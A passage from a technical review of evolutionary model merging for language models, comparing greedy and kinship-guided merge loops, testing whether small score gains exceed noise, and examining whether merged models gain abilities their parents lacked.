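The plain loop is greedy. In each generation, it uses SLERP to merge every pair of the three best models found so far and ignores the rest of the pool.

In the first generation, merging the three pairs of seeds produced models scoring 62.17, 64.02 and 66.84. Only the model scoring 66.84, model-1-3, which merged MetaMath and Open-chat, beat the best seed. The top three models were then model-1-3, Open-chat and model-1-2, which merged Instruct and Open-chat.

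In the second generation, merging model-1-3 with Open-chat gave model-2-1, which scored 68.72. The two merges that involved model-1-2 scored 61.47 and 61.32, nearly four points below the mean of their parents' scores. Model-1-2, the last model in the top three with any of Instruct's weights, then dropped out, so the greedy loop could only recombine MetaMath and Open-chat after that.

No model from generation 3 or 4 beat model-2-1. Generation 3 produced models scoring 68.59 and 67.74, and the best model from generation 4 scored 68.53. Hu and colleagues report a plateau from generation 2. The loop should have continued under their stopping rule, since a model from generation 4 had just entered the top three. But the parents in generation 4 had a kinship of at least 0.94, so a fifth generation would probably have changed little.

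Model-3-1 shows why merge gain is a poor measure of progress. Its parents, model-2-1 and Open-chat, scored 68.72 and 66.28, for a mean of 67.50. Model-3-1 scored 68.59, a merge gain of +1.09, yet it was 0.13 points worse than model-2-1. The gain is positive only because Open-chat pulls the mean down. Model-2-1's own merge gain of +2.16 was mostly progress, because it beat its better parent by 1.88 points.

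The proposal to stop merging when kinship exceeds 0.9 would also have ruled out Model-2-1, the best model of the greedy run, if the threshold were applied to each merge. Its parents had a kinship of 0.93.

### Random merging and single merges

For comparison, Hu and colleagues merged randomly chosen models from the whole pool. The best merge, in generation 3, scored 68.55, only 0.17 points below the greedy loop's best. But random merging was much less reliable. After the first generation, its scores ranged from 55.39 to 68.55, while the last five greedy merges scored between 67.74 and 68.59.

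They also merged all three seeds in one step. A weighted average scored 67.66, and DARE combined with TIES scored 68.05, which is 1.77 points above the best seed. The greedy loop gained 2.44 points over the same seed, so most of its improvement didn't require a loop. Each one-step merge was tried at only one setting, without tuning, and some failed. TIES without DARE averaged 50.37 because its GSM8K score fell to 8.79.

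Merge order also affects the result. Merging two seeds with SLERP and then adding the third gave averages of 58.84, 61.35 or 68.11, depending on the order. A loop that fixes one order early can therefore miss a much better model made from the same seeds.

### The extra merge with a distant relative

The kinship-guided version keeps the greedy merges and adds one more in each generation:

1. Find the best model so far.
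2. Among the other candidates, find the one with the lowest kinship to it.
3. Merge the two, add the result to the pool and score it along with the others.

In generation 2, this extra merge produced model-2-exp, which scored 68.11. Hu and colleagues don't name its parents, but the kinship between them was −0.02. Instruct was the only model in the pool that shared no ancestry with model-1-3, the best model at the time. Model-2-exp also has the same three test scores as one of the sequential merges of all three seeds. So the extra step almost certainly brought back Instruct, the seed with the lowest average, which the greedy rule had discarded.

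The published algorithm would not have done this, because it takes the distant partner only from models that are in the current top three and were made in the previous generation. In generation 2, the only such model was model-1-2, which the greedy step was merging with model-1-3 anyway. Repeating the experiment would require letting the search choose partners from earlier generations than the published rule allows.

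Merging model-2-exp with model-2-1 gave model-3-3, which scored 69.06. The guided run reached its highest published average, 69.13, with model-5-1 in generation 5.

| Model | How it arose | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | Seed | 44.89 | 75.77 | 70.51 | 63.72 |
| Instruct | Seed | 68.26 | 77.19 | 40.03 | 61.82 |
| Open-chat | Seed | 52.15 | 80.74 | 65.96 | 66.28 |
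| model-1-3 | MetaMath + Open-chat | 48.96 | 78.69 | 72.86 | 66.84 |
| model-2-1 | model-1-3 + Open-chat | 50.94 | 80.11 | 75.13 | 68.72 |
| model-3-1 | model-2-1 + Open-chat | 51.95 | 80.51 | 73.31 | 68.59 |
| Best random merge | Random, generation 3 | 54.32 | 78.53 | 72.81 | 68.55 |
| model-2-exp | model-1-3 + Instruct (inferred) | 61.01 | 79.56 | 63.76 | 68.11 |
| model-3-3 | model-2-1 + model-2-exp | 56.95 | 80.25 | 70.00 | 69.06 |
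| model-5-1 | Guided, generation 5 | 54.85 | 79.37 | 73.31 | 69.13 |

### What the averages hide

Model-2-1 answers 75.13% of GSM8K questions correctly, about 61 more questions than the best seed, MetaMath, which scores 70.51%. But it scores 17 points below Instruct on TruthfulQA, as expected for a model with no Instruct in its ancestry. No merge in the experiment matched Open-chat on Winogrande.

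Using the best of the three seeds for each test would give an average of (68.26 + 80.74 + 70.51) / 3 = 73.17. A merged model could in principle exceed this, since it can outscore all three seeds on a given test. But 73.17 is a fair standard for a method meant to combine its parents' strengths, and the best merge falls four points short of it. The greedy loop closed 35% of the gap between the best single seed and 73.17, and the guided loop closed 41%.

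The difference between the greedy and guided winners is mostly a trade between tests. Compared with model-2-1, model-5-1 gains 3.9 points on TruthfulQA and loses 1.8 on GSM8K and 0.7 on Winogrande. (These scores actually average 69.18, slightly above the published 69.13.)

### Could 0.41 points be chance?

Both models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise than it would be with separate samples. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the error. If the models differ in this way on a share d of the questions, the standard error of the difference in their averages is roughly

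⅓ · √(d/817 + d/1267 + d/1319)

where the three numbers are the sizes of TruthfulQA, Winogrande and GSM8K. For d = 10% this comes to 0.55 points, and for d = 5% to 0.39. The advantage of 0.41 would reach two standard errors only if the models differed on about 1.4% of questions or fewer. Their GSM8K scores are 1.8 points apart, so they must differ on more than that on GSM8K alone. The estimate is a little too high, because TruthfulQA gives partial credit, but the advantage is still about the size one could expect from the choice of questions.

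The change on TruthfulQA is harder to dismiss as noise. The guided winner leads by 3.9 points, and with d = 10%, the standard error on that test alone is 1.1 points. Kinship guidance therefore probably produced a model with a different balance of skills, but it is unclear whether that model is better overall.

Selection adds to the uncertainty because Hu and colleagues report scores on the same questions that the loop used to choose models, so the winning scores are likely to include some luck. The guided run also had more chances to be lucky, with 19 merges against 11, but this deserves limited weight because it had already reached 69.06 after its first 11.

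### Two other sets of seed models

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison twice. In one experiment, they kept MetaMath and Open-chat but replaced Instruct with a coding model and Winogrande with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In the other, they used three versions of Meta's Llama-2, each fine-tuned for one of the original three tests.

| Seed models | Best seed | Best greedy merge | Best guided merge | Mean of the seeds' best scores |
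|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original tests | 66.28 | 68.72 (generation 2) | 69.13 (generation 5) | 73.17 |
| Mistral, with coding | 44.37 | 47.34 (generation 3) | 48.47 (generation 3) | 48.41 |
| Llama-2 | 50.1 | 53.2 (generation 2) | 53.4 (generation 6) | 57.5 |

Guidance does best on the coding set. The guided winner beats the greedy winner by 1.13 points, almost entirely because of GSM8K, where it scores 74.37 against 69.22. It also beats the average from choosing the best seed for each test, but by only 0.06 points, less than the 0.2 points that a single HumanEval problem is worth. No merge in this experiment beat the coding seed on HumanEval.

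The Llama-2 result is much weaker than the table suggests. The published test scores of the two winners average 53.27 and 53.33, so the guided winner leads by about 0.07 points after four more generations. In every pool, greedy selection reached its best average in generation 2 or 3, and further generations, as many as four in the coding experiment, did not improve it.

In all three experiments, Hu and colleagues stopped the guided run once it had found a more promising model than the greedy run. This favours the guided run in the comparison, since it could continue until it got ahead. It also means that nobody knows where the guided runs would have levelled off. The original guided run was already slowing. Its best score rose by 0.34 points in generation 3, did not rise in generation 4, and rose by 0.07 in generation 5.

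### What escaping a local optimum amounts to

The greedy plateau at 68.72 was a local optimum. The three seeds could have produced better models, but the selection rule had discarded the models needed to make them. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), one selected model had an ancestor that scored 0.476, below both of its parents (0.528 and 0.488), and a strictly greedy rule would probably have dropped that ancestor too.

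But Instruct was in the pool from the start, so recovering it after it was discarded was not a new discovery. A search will eventually run out of useful ways to mix it in. The guided run found a better model, but it used only SLERP, so all its models stay within the seeds' linear span.

Hu and colleagues offer an informal hypothesis consistent with this, though they say they lack the evidence to confirm it. Repeated merging may work like a binary search, in which early merges sample widely separated points in weight space, selection keeps the better half, and the region narrows until the models settle near an optimum. If they are right, even a successful search will level off. A kinship rule could help the models settle near a better optimum, but it wouldn't prevent them from settling.

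More seeds would give the search more to work with, with diminishing returns. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, made 10,866 merges from up to nine specialists at a time, using base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They found that the average loss follows

loss = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

where k is the number of specialists merged, N is the size of the base model and b is a small correction. The floor L∞ falls as the model gets larger, but adding specialists only brings the loss closer to it. If b is zero, merging five specialists already achieves 80% of the possible reduction from a single one, and nine achieve 89%. The reason is that averaging k updates divides their variance by k, and near the base model the excess loss is roughly proportional to that variance. These were single merges with equal weights, so a loop that selects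 good combinations could do better than the average. The formula does suggest that enlarging a closed pool with similar specialists moves the plateau less and less.

### Later experiments with several rounds

Later papers have mostly cited the plateau without rerunning the experiment. The closest test of further rounds comes from *EvoGM*, which trains a small network to propose mixing coefficients and, at the end of each round, replaces the source models with the best merges. In one comparison, which merged three models and averaged two tasks, the results were:

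| Rounds | Score on selection questions | Score on separate test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.46 | 40.15 |
| 3 | 51.04 | 41.80 |
| 5 | 52.64 | 41.95 |

Going from one round to three raised the score on the separate questions by 1.65 points. Going from three to five raised it by only 0.15, while the score on the selection questions rose by 1.60. The search seems to have overfit to its selection questions in those last two rounds, although the differences are small. In the paper's main experiment, scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, even when averaged over eight tasks.

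*EvoGM* also compares its method with a version that keeps the original source models throughout. The full method averages about half a point higher over eight tasks, but only because it scores almost ten points higher on GSM8K. Without that test, its average is slightly lower. The comparison may also be unfair, because the paper says that both versions merged four models, yet the full version's test scores are identical to those from its main experiment, which merged ten.

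Restarting from merged models can also lower scores. When the same paper added the restart to PSO-Merging, a method that moves a swarm of candidates towards the best ones found so far, the average score fell from 40.2 to 34.3 and the GSM8K score fell from 36.8 to 20.6. The benefit of using merges as new parents therefore depends on the search method.

### Merging over time, with new training between merges

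The longest controlled sequences don't merge from a fixed set of models. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) ran three lineages of a small Qwen model for six generations. In every generation, each lineage learned one new skill from 300 examples, with 150 older examples mixed in to prevent forgetting. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, so early on each had skills the others lacked, but by the end none did.

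| Rule for merging | Average accuracy after six generations |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge early, then stop | 0.79 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |

Optional merging led 0.68 to 0.60 at the start because it passed skills between lineages sooner, but the lead was gone by the end. A single model taught all six skills without merging also reached 0.80, so merging only affected how quickly the lineages approached the final level set by training.

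Compulsory merging kept pace for three generations and then collapsed. Gilestro attributes the damage from each bad merge to conflicting conventions, such as one lineage answering two-way questions with "yes" or "no" and another with "1" or "2". These conflicts don't explain the timing of the collapse, because the lineages still collapsed from the fourth generation after he moved the conflicting skills to the last two. The models' growing training age and number of skills remain possible causes, but the experiment can't separate them. A greedy loop like that of Hu and colleagues is partly protected from this kind of collapse because a bad merge doesn't replace its parents.

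Gilestro also tested whether one can predict a bad merge, which matters for any rule based on kinship. Across 39 pairs of specialists, the share of questions on which the parents gave different answers had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the damage from merging. The similarity of the parents' weight changes had almost no correlation with the damage. This similarity had looked like the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60, until he added pairs that shared training data without contradicting each other.

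This fits the results from the closed pools. Among Llama-2 models, Hu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.74 between kinship and the average difference in two models' test scores, so low kinship helps find a partner with different strengths. But it is not enough to predict whether the two will combine well. In their Mistral experiment, the two worst merges had parents with a kinship of 0.57 and 0.58, while both closer and more distant pairs produced good models.

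In *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024) followed merging for much longer, with sequences of 20, 50 and 100 tasks. They used a model that matches images with text and trained a new specialist at every step. Methods that always trained from the original base model and merged all the specialists worked poorly. The best of them scored 54.6% on a combined measure of new and retained knowledge, while ordinary continued training that revisits old data scored 59.1%.

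The most successful method merged each new specialist into a running average of its predecessors, then trained the next specialist from the result. It kept improving through all 100 steps, while other methods started well but declined towards the end. The choice of merging operation made little difference. Every step also added data that no earlier model had seen, so the results show that merging can accumulate what training adds, but a fixed set of models receives no further training.

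## Whether merged models gain abilities their parents lacked

A merged model can have a higher average score than its parents without being able to do anything they couldn't. Suppose someone merges a model that speaks Japanese with one that solves maths problems in English. The merged model might keep both skills but only use them separately. It might combine them and solve maths problems in Japanese, which neither parent did well. Or it might gain a skill that neither parent had in any form, such as playing chess.

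A parent model can also seem to lack a skill that it has. The test may have happened to include questions it gets wrong, or the model may have answered in the wrong format or had only one attempt at a problem it would sometimes solve.

### A Japanese model that does mathematics

The best-known evidence comes from Akiba and colleagues, who merged three models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B: Shisa Gamma, which is fluent in Japanese, and WizardMath and Abel, which specialise in mathematics in English. The final test was 250 problems from the GSM8K test set, translated into Japanese. To select merges, they translated the other 1,069 test problems instead of using the training set, because open maths models had already been trained on that set. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

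They searched for good weights with CMA-ES, an algorithm that samples candidates from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that score well. Each candidate combined DARE and TIES and used six numbers, two for each parent: the weight on its task vector and the share of the vector's entries to keep. Using separate numbers for different groups of layers did not notably improve the results. In the best of 1,000 candidates, the three weights were similar and added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the task vectors instead of averaging them.

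A separate search looked for a path through the layers of two parents by keeping or skipping each of 192 slots. It also tuned a multiplier for each jump between layers, because a layer may receive inputs unlike those it received in training. Finally, the researchers ran this layer search with the best weight blend and Shisa Gamma as the parents.

| Model | Maths, Japanese answers required | Maths, second protocol | Average of nine Japanese tests |
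|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 29.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 38.8 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 28.0 | 56.5 |
| Weight blend of all three | 52.0 | 50.0 | 70.5 |
| Layer search, Abel and Shisa Gamma | 36.4 | 30.0 | 53.2 |
| Layer search, weight blend and Shisa Gamma | 55.2 | 40.0 | 66.2 |

On the main test, the weight blend solved 130 problems and Abel solved 75. The difference is about five standard errors, too large to be luck with the questions. The layer search without blending solved only 16 more problems than Abel, and its lead over the best parent disappears under the second protocol.

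Much of the blend's success depends on the search. Merging the same parents with standard settings gave 35.2% for DARE with TIES and 4.4% for TIES alone. Sakana AI says its researchers had also tried to merge Japanese and maths models by hand but failed to find a good recipe. The selection problems were also useful as training data, and fine-tuning WizardMath on them raised its score from 18.4% to 43.2%. But the fine-tuning lowered WizardMath's average on the general Japanese tests, where the blend beat all its parents.

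### What the parents could already do

The second protocol comes from a standard set of Japanese benchmarks. Among other differences, its prompts include worked examples. Under this protocol, WizardMath's score more than doubles, and the merged model's lead over its best parent falls from 22 points to 11. That lead is still about 2.5 standard errors, but roughly half of the original advantage seems to have depended on how the test was given.

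Akiba and colleagues examined problems that a layer-stacked model solved and its maths parent did not. In some cases the maths parent had reasoned correctly but in English instead of the required Japanese. In others it had misunderstood the Japanese question or made a reasoning mistake.

WizardMath scores 83.2% on GSM8K in English, so most of the mathematical ability was already present before the merge. The merged model made some of it available in Japanese, which is a useful combination of skills but not a new kind of skill.

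A fairer comparison would let the parents cooperate, for instance by translating each question into English before WizardMath answers it. *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models* (2025) includes such a baseline, in which one specialist's output becomes the next one's input. Akiba and colleagues tried translation on one problem, about Setsubun, the day before the traditional start of spring. The models were given the dates on which spring began in two years and had to add up the months and days of the two Setsubun dates. The merged model got the correct answer, 9. WizardMath answered 11 in English because it lacked the knowledge that Setsubun falls a day earlier. Shisa Gamma had this knowledge but got one date wrong, then added the dates into a nonsensical third date. Solving the problem clearly takes both skills, but it is a single case chosen for illustration.

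Another of their examples shows ability being lost. Asked for the inner volume of three boxes with walls an inch thick, WizardMath correctly answered 72 cubic inches in English, but the merged model answered 351 in Japanese. (The Japanese version misspells "thickness" as a word that sounds the same and means "heat", which may not have helped.)

The blend also improved on tests unrelated to maths. On JAQKET, a set of Japanese quiz questions, it scored 77.7%, compared with 69.0% for its best parent. Shisa Gamma's developers had fine-tuned it from another Japanese model, which scores 89.5% on the same test. So the blend may have recovered knowledge that remained in Shisa Gamma but no longer showed reliably in its answers.

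The main result held for other models. Two 13-billion-parameter parents scored 13.2% and 8.0% on the Japanese maths test, and a blend of their weights scored 31.2%. Akiba and colleagues also merged Shisa Gamma with the language component of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The merged model described a green traffic light as "blue", as Japanese speakers do, while LLaVA called it green. This model also combined its parents' skills, vision and knowledge of Japan. M2N2's merge of a maths model with a web-shopping agent is a similar case.

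### Solving sums by writing programs

In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether merging can combine skills. They used GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with the numbers replaced by awkward ones. In one problem, a grandmother cuts each of her five apple pies into 425,558 pieces. A model can set up the problem correctly and still get the multiplication wrong, so it does better to write a short program and let a computer run it, which requires both mathematical reasoning and coding.

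Starting from Llama-7B, researchers trained one set of LoRA weights on maths and another on code, then merged the two. The base model solved 5.91% of the test problems, the code specialist 8.04%, the maths specialist 14.18% and the merged model 21.11%. A single model trained on both datasets solved 18.8%.

They argue that the merged model must have solved problems that neither specialist could. Assume that both specialists still solve everything the base model solves. Together they then solve at most

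14.18 + 8.04 − 5.91 = 16.31%

of the problems. The merged model beats this by 4.8 points, or about 63 of the 1,319 problems.

The argument depends heavily on that assumption, which may not hold because fine-tuning often makes a model forget things. Without it, the specialists could together solve up to 14.18 + 8.04 = 22.22% of the problems, which is more than the merged model. But their combined total would reach the merged model's 21.11% only if the problems they both solved made up no more than 1.1% of the test. So small an overlap is unlikely, since problems that are easy for one specialist tend to be easy for the other. The merged model therefore probably did solve some problems that both specialists failed, though the number could be well below 63.

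Formatting is a weaker objection here than in the Japanese experiment, because the merged model produced code more than 99% of the time and producing code is part of the skill being tested. The objection about repeated attempts still applies. Each model gave one nearly deterministic answer per question, and a specialist might have solved some of the supposedly new problems if given several attempts.

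This method also isn't merging in the strict sense, because Prabhakar and colleagues used gradient training on a small sample of the specialists' data to set the mixing weights in each layer. The trained weights did better than fixed equal weights.

*LatentSkill* (2026) tried something similar with an agent that acts in simulated households. Adding a "Pick" skill to a "Look" skill produced four more successes in 31 episodes and lost none. If each change had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four would have been gains one time in 16, so this is weak evidence.

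### Questions that every starting model failed

*Model Swarms* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on average, 44.8% of the questions that every starting model had answered incorrectly were answered correctly by at least one model after the search. The share ranged from 36.0% to 53.5% across datasets.

The researchers began with ten versions of Google's Gemma-7B, each fine-tuned on different data, and blended random pairs to make 20. They then adjusted each model's weights in small steps towards those of the best models found so far, using scores on up to 200 questions to guide the search. They tested the winner on separate questions.

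The 44.8% measures coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in a group gets right, rather than the ability of any one model. Chance alone can raise coverage. On a four-option question, the format of some of the paper's benchmarks, such as MMLU, two independent random guesses include the right answer 1 − (3/4)² ≈ 44% of the time. The models weren't guessing at random, and their answers were probably similar after the search, but a figure of this size doesn't require new skills. A useful control would change the starting models' weights slightly at random and count how many of the failed questions they then got right.

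The models also answered by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next piece of text. A model that gives the right answer in 20% of random samples can fail every time under greedy decoding, even though ten random samples would include it 89% of the time. Feng and colleagues don't report repeated sampling from the starting models, so the search may have made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce, as Huang and colleagues' sharpening does.

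The scores of the single best model are more convincing. It scored 45.9% on 1,000 GSM8K questions, compared with 23.7% for the best starting model and 27.9% for fine-tuning on the 200 selection questions. Feng and colleagues also ran a search without the best starting model, and the result still beat that model by an average of 35.4% across four datasets.

These results come from the best of 200 to 1,000 runs, chosen by selection score. On NLGraph, a test of reasoning about networks, the best starting model scored 53.5% and the chosen model scored 67.2%. The average over runs was 58.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If that average was measured on the test questions, a typical run gained 5 points, compared with nearly 14 for the chosen run.

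Answer format may also have contributed. Answers had a length limit, as short as ten tokens (words or parts of words) on some tasks, which penalises a model that is slow to get to the point. Feng and colleagues also found that the search made models much less sensitive to how a question was phrased. That is a real improvement, but in how reliably a model uses its skills.

They tested whether abilities combine by selecting models for both general knowledge and NLGraph, then evaluating them on questions that require linking several facts. These models did better than models selected for either task alone, even though the search never used scores from the target task. The result is good evidence of combination, and the design is cleaner than selecting merges on the task one wants to improve.

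They also suggest that the ability was already there, as "implicit expertise" in weak models that the search activates, and they describe the method as adapting what models know rather than teaching them new information. The method didn't reliably make models better at predicting given text, a rough test of memorisation. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* also reports newly solved questions, but its system creates new tasks as it runs.

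### Stacking and repeating layers

Layer stacking can make a model larger than its parents, so it might seem likelier to produce something new. The simplest version repeats layers from a single parent. In 2024, a developer who posts as dnhkng repeated seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B without changing any weights, and the resulting model took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard. *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (dnhkng, 2026) reports that the model improved on every benchmark, while repeating a single layer did nothing and repeating too many made the model worse. The post adds that the top four models are still descendants of this one, but Hugging Face had retired the leaderboard before the post was written, so newer models could no longer displace them.

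dnhkng, in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, repeated the experiment on the newer Qwen3.5-27B. The search used 16 arithmetic questions and 16 questions about emotions in social situations, and a final comparison of 397 versions used 120 and 139. The most efficient versions each repeated one continuous block near the middle of the network:

| Layers repeated | Increase in size | Gain in arithmetic | Gain in emotional understanding |
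|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | +0.018 | +0.095 |
| 3 | 4.7% | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| 5 | 7.8% | +0.028 | +0.098 |
| 8 | 12.5% | +0.028 | +0.101 |

The arithmetic gain of 0.028 equals about three questions out of 120. The gain in emotional understanding is larger, and most of it came from repeating a single layer, contrary to what dnhkng found with Qwen2-72B.

Adding more repeated blocks brought diminishing returns. On the small question sets, the best version with two repeated blocks gained a combined 0.221 on the two tests and was 12.5% larger than the original. The best version with four gained 0.240 and was 48.4% larger.

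dnhkng suggests that the middle layers work on meaning, largely independent of language, so their output still makes sense as input to the same layers. In Qwen3.5-27B, an English and a Chinese sentence with the same content had more similar hidden states, on average, than two sentences in the same language about different things. If this is right, a repeated block gives the model a second pass at the same reasoning. The extra computation could help it use what it knows, but the copied weights contain no new knowledge.

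It isn't clear which models benefit from repeating layers. *CircuitProbe* (2026) found that it improved results by 0.4% to 10.0% on tests of 250 questions for models with fewer than three billion parameters, but harmed models with seven billion or more. That conflicts with dnhkng's results for models with 27 and 72 billion parameters.

None of these versions needed later training to be useful. dnhkng expects a little fine-tuning where the model loops back would help further, but hasn't tried it. Stacking layers from different parents is harder. An untuned stack of Akiba and colleagues' models scored 0.0% on Japanese maths. Removing the tuned multipliers from their best stacked model lowered its score by more than 20 points. They also found that the multipliers don't help if one parent has had much more fine-tuning than the other.

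Some of the apparent benefit of stacking layers from different models may come from leaving out a layer that hurt performance. One search dropped layer 30 of a maths model called MetaMath early in the path. Removing that layer from MetaMath without merging raised its score on Japanese maths from 8% to 10%, a difference of only five problems.

### What the hidden states contain

Behavioural tests can miss knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, looked for such knowledge in merges of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B models. They used five methods to merge the general instruction-following version with either the maths or the coding version. They then trained simple classifiers to predict linguistic properties from the last layer's hidden states, across more than 160 tasks.

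On ordinary benchmarks, the merged models mostly scored between their parents, and some did worse than both. But the classifiers often identified word structure (morphology) and sentence structure (syntax) more accurately from the merged models than from either parent. Nearly every merging method produced this improvement when the other parent was the maths model. The effect was weaker with the coding model, and the models differed less on reasoning, meaning and discourse.

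Sigrist and Waldis think merging combines complementary knowledge of structure from the two parents. Averaging could also make information easier to read by cancelling some of the noise in each parent's hidden states, as averaging several measurements does. Either way, the more readable information didn't lead to better answers. The strongest correlations with benchmark performance, for morphology and syntax, were only 0.14 to 0.33. The result is therefore better described as more accessible information than as a new ability. The study covers only English, one family of models and the last layer.

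### Whether a second round builds on the first

Merging could produce many new abilities by combining existing skills, since ten separate skills can form 1,013 combinations of two or more. But growth would be open-ended only if merged models kept using newly gained abilities to form further ones.

Akiba and colleagues come closest to testing this, because their final models put a successful weight blend through a second search:

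| Test | Best parent | Weight blend | After the layer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese maths, 7B | 30.0 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| Same, second protocol | 38.8 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Japanese maths, 13B | 13.2 | 31.2 | 34.0 |
| Same, second protocol | 18.0 | 24.8 | 30.8 |
| Questions about general images | 14.3 | 19.7 | 20.4 |
| Questions about images of Japan | 41.1 | 51.2 | 47.6 |

(For the images, the best parent is LLaVA, since the Japanese model can't process images.)

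The second stage improved four of the six results. In the first row, it solved eight more problems, which is two standard errors only if the two models disagreed on 16 problems or fewer. Under the second protocol, that gain becomes a loss, but the gain for the 13-billion-parameter models holds up. So a second stage can sometimes help. In every case, though, it targeted the same task as the first stage and merged in a parent that had already been used, so it could only improve a combination that the first stage had made.

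*Darwin Family* describes "recursive multi-generation evolution", but its main results don't include scores comparing second-generation models with their parents. Its flagship merged model scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while its parents scored 85.5% and 86.2%. It beat the better parent by less than two questions out of 198. Feng and colleagues suggest that another search could start from the adapted models their search produces, but they don't test this.

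To test repeated merging, researchers could first make a model that does maths in Japanese, then merge it with a coding model and see whether the result can write programs to solve Japanese problems with awkward numbers. They would also have to merge all the original models in one step, since a single average can often replace repeated averaging. If the one-step merge did equally well, the intermediate model would have been unnecessary. Combining three skills may be difficult. When Prabhakar and colleagues merged models trained on three different prompt formats, every merging method did worse than training one model on all three.

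## Diversity, random mutation and larger pools

Gains from merging within a closed pool level off once the models have grown alike or the selection rule has discarded something useful. Researchers have tried to get past this point while still relying mainly on merging. Some changed the selection rule so that different kinds of model survive; kinship-guided selection is a simple example. Others added random changes to the weights or started with more models.

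### Competition for questions

M2N2, the method with movable split points, protects variety without measuring the distance between models. Abrantes, Lange and Tang of Sakana AI, who present it in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, keep an archive of 15 or 20 models. At each step their program merges two parents with SLERP, using a random mixing ratio and split point. The offspring enters the archive if it beats the worst model there. A model's fitness is

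fitness(i) = Σⱼ cⱼ · s(i, j) / (zⱼ + ε)

where s(i, j) is model i's score on question j, zⱼ is the whole archive's total score on that question, cⱼ is the number of points available for it, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With right-or-wrong questions cⱼ is 1, so the models that solve a question split one point between them.

Suppose models A and B both solve questions 1, 2 and 3, while C solves only 3 and 4. A and B each earn ½ + ½ + ⅓ = 1⅓ points. C also earns ⅓ + 1 = 1⅓ points, because it is the only model that solves question 4. If the models were ranked by the number of questions solved instead, C would be dropped first.

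The program draws the first parent according to fitness and the second according to its "attraction" to the first:

attraction(A, B) = Σⱼ cⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · max(s(B, j) − s(A, j), 0)

B's attraction for A depends only on the questions on which B does better than A, and rarely solved questions count most. In the example, B's attraction for A is 0 and C's is 1, so A merges with C. Unlike kinship, which compares weights, attraction compares answers. This is risky because Gilestro found that parents that answer differently tend to merge worse. However, M2N2 keeps failed offspring out of the archive.

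Competition also uses more information from the answer key. A model's total score on GSM8K's 1,319 questions conveys at most 10.4 bits, while a record of which questions it got right can convey up to 1,319 bits.

### What diversity gained in language models

Abrantes and colleagues merged two models derived from Llama-2, each with seven billion weights. WizardMath specialises in maths, and AgentEvol acts in simulated environments. They tested the merged models on GSM8K and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each search method had 1,000 evaluations for selecting models, using questions separate from the test questions, and its scores are averages over three runs.

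| Model or search method | GSM8K | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.22 | 0.00 | 37.11 |
| AgentEvol | 6.29 | 88.88 | 47.59 |
| M2N2 | 40.16 | 86.81 | 63.49 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.34 | 85.75 | 63.04 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.34 | 87.95 | 61.15 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.72 | 83.57 | 60.14 |
| Plain genetic algorithm | 32.20 | 87.91 | 60.05 |
| CMA-ES, one coefficient per layer | 47.19 | 50.93 | 49.06 |

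M2N2's average is far above either specialist's, but the merged model solves about 450 fewer maths problems than WizardMath and is worse than AgentEvol at shopping. Using WizardMath for maths and AgentEvol for shopping would give an average of 81.55. M2N2 closes 47% of the gap between the specialist with the higher average and that figure, while the plain genetic algorithm, which has no competition for questions, closes 37%.

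The movable split points seem to account for much of M2N2's advantage. Removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points, while removing attraction lowered it by less than half a point, which is within the variation between runs. This experiment is therefore weak evidence for attraction, though Abrantes and colleagues call both crucial.

They also measured variety by how evenly the models in the archive split between right and wrong answers on each question. Under the plain genetic algorithm, variety fell almost to zero as the whole archive converged on a single solution. Under M2N2, it rose at first and then declined gradually as weak models dropped out. Variety kept rising under MAP-Elites, which reserves a place for each combination of maths and shopping scores, but the method did no better than the genetic algorithm because many of its places went to weak models.

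M2N2 still loses variety, but more slowly. In a separate experiment with small image classifiers, larger archives and stronger competition slowed early progress but delayed convergence until the models were better. The language-model runs were too short to show where M2N2 would level off.

M2N2 did beat all its source models in one case. It merged four image generators into a model with an FID of 13.2, compared with 18.2 for the best source. FID measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. CMA-ES reached 13.5 on the same task, so little of the gain depended on M2N2's way of preserving diversity.

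*EvoGM* reports a similar delay from replacing its source models with merges partway through a search. Two rival methods stopped improving at around the fifth iteration, while EvoGM's scores fluctuated after the replacement and then rose further. Because the merges were made from the original models, the replacement changed the course of the search without adding new material.

### Growing a classifier from random weights

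Abrantes and colleagues also used M2N2 to train models "from scratch" to recognise handwritten digits. They started with random networks of 19,210 weights and evolved them by both merging them and adding Gaussian noise to the weights. M2N2 reached about the same accuracy as CMA-ES, and ten runs took about one hour, compared with 15 for CMA-ES.

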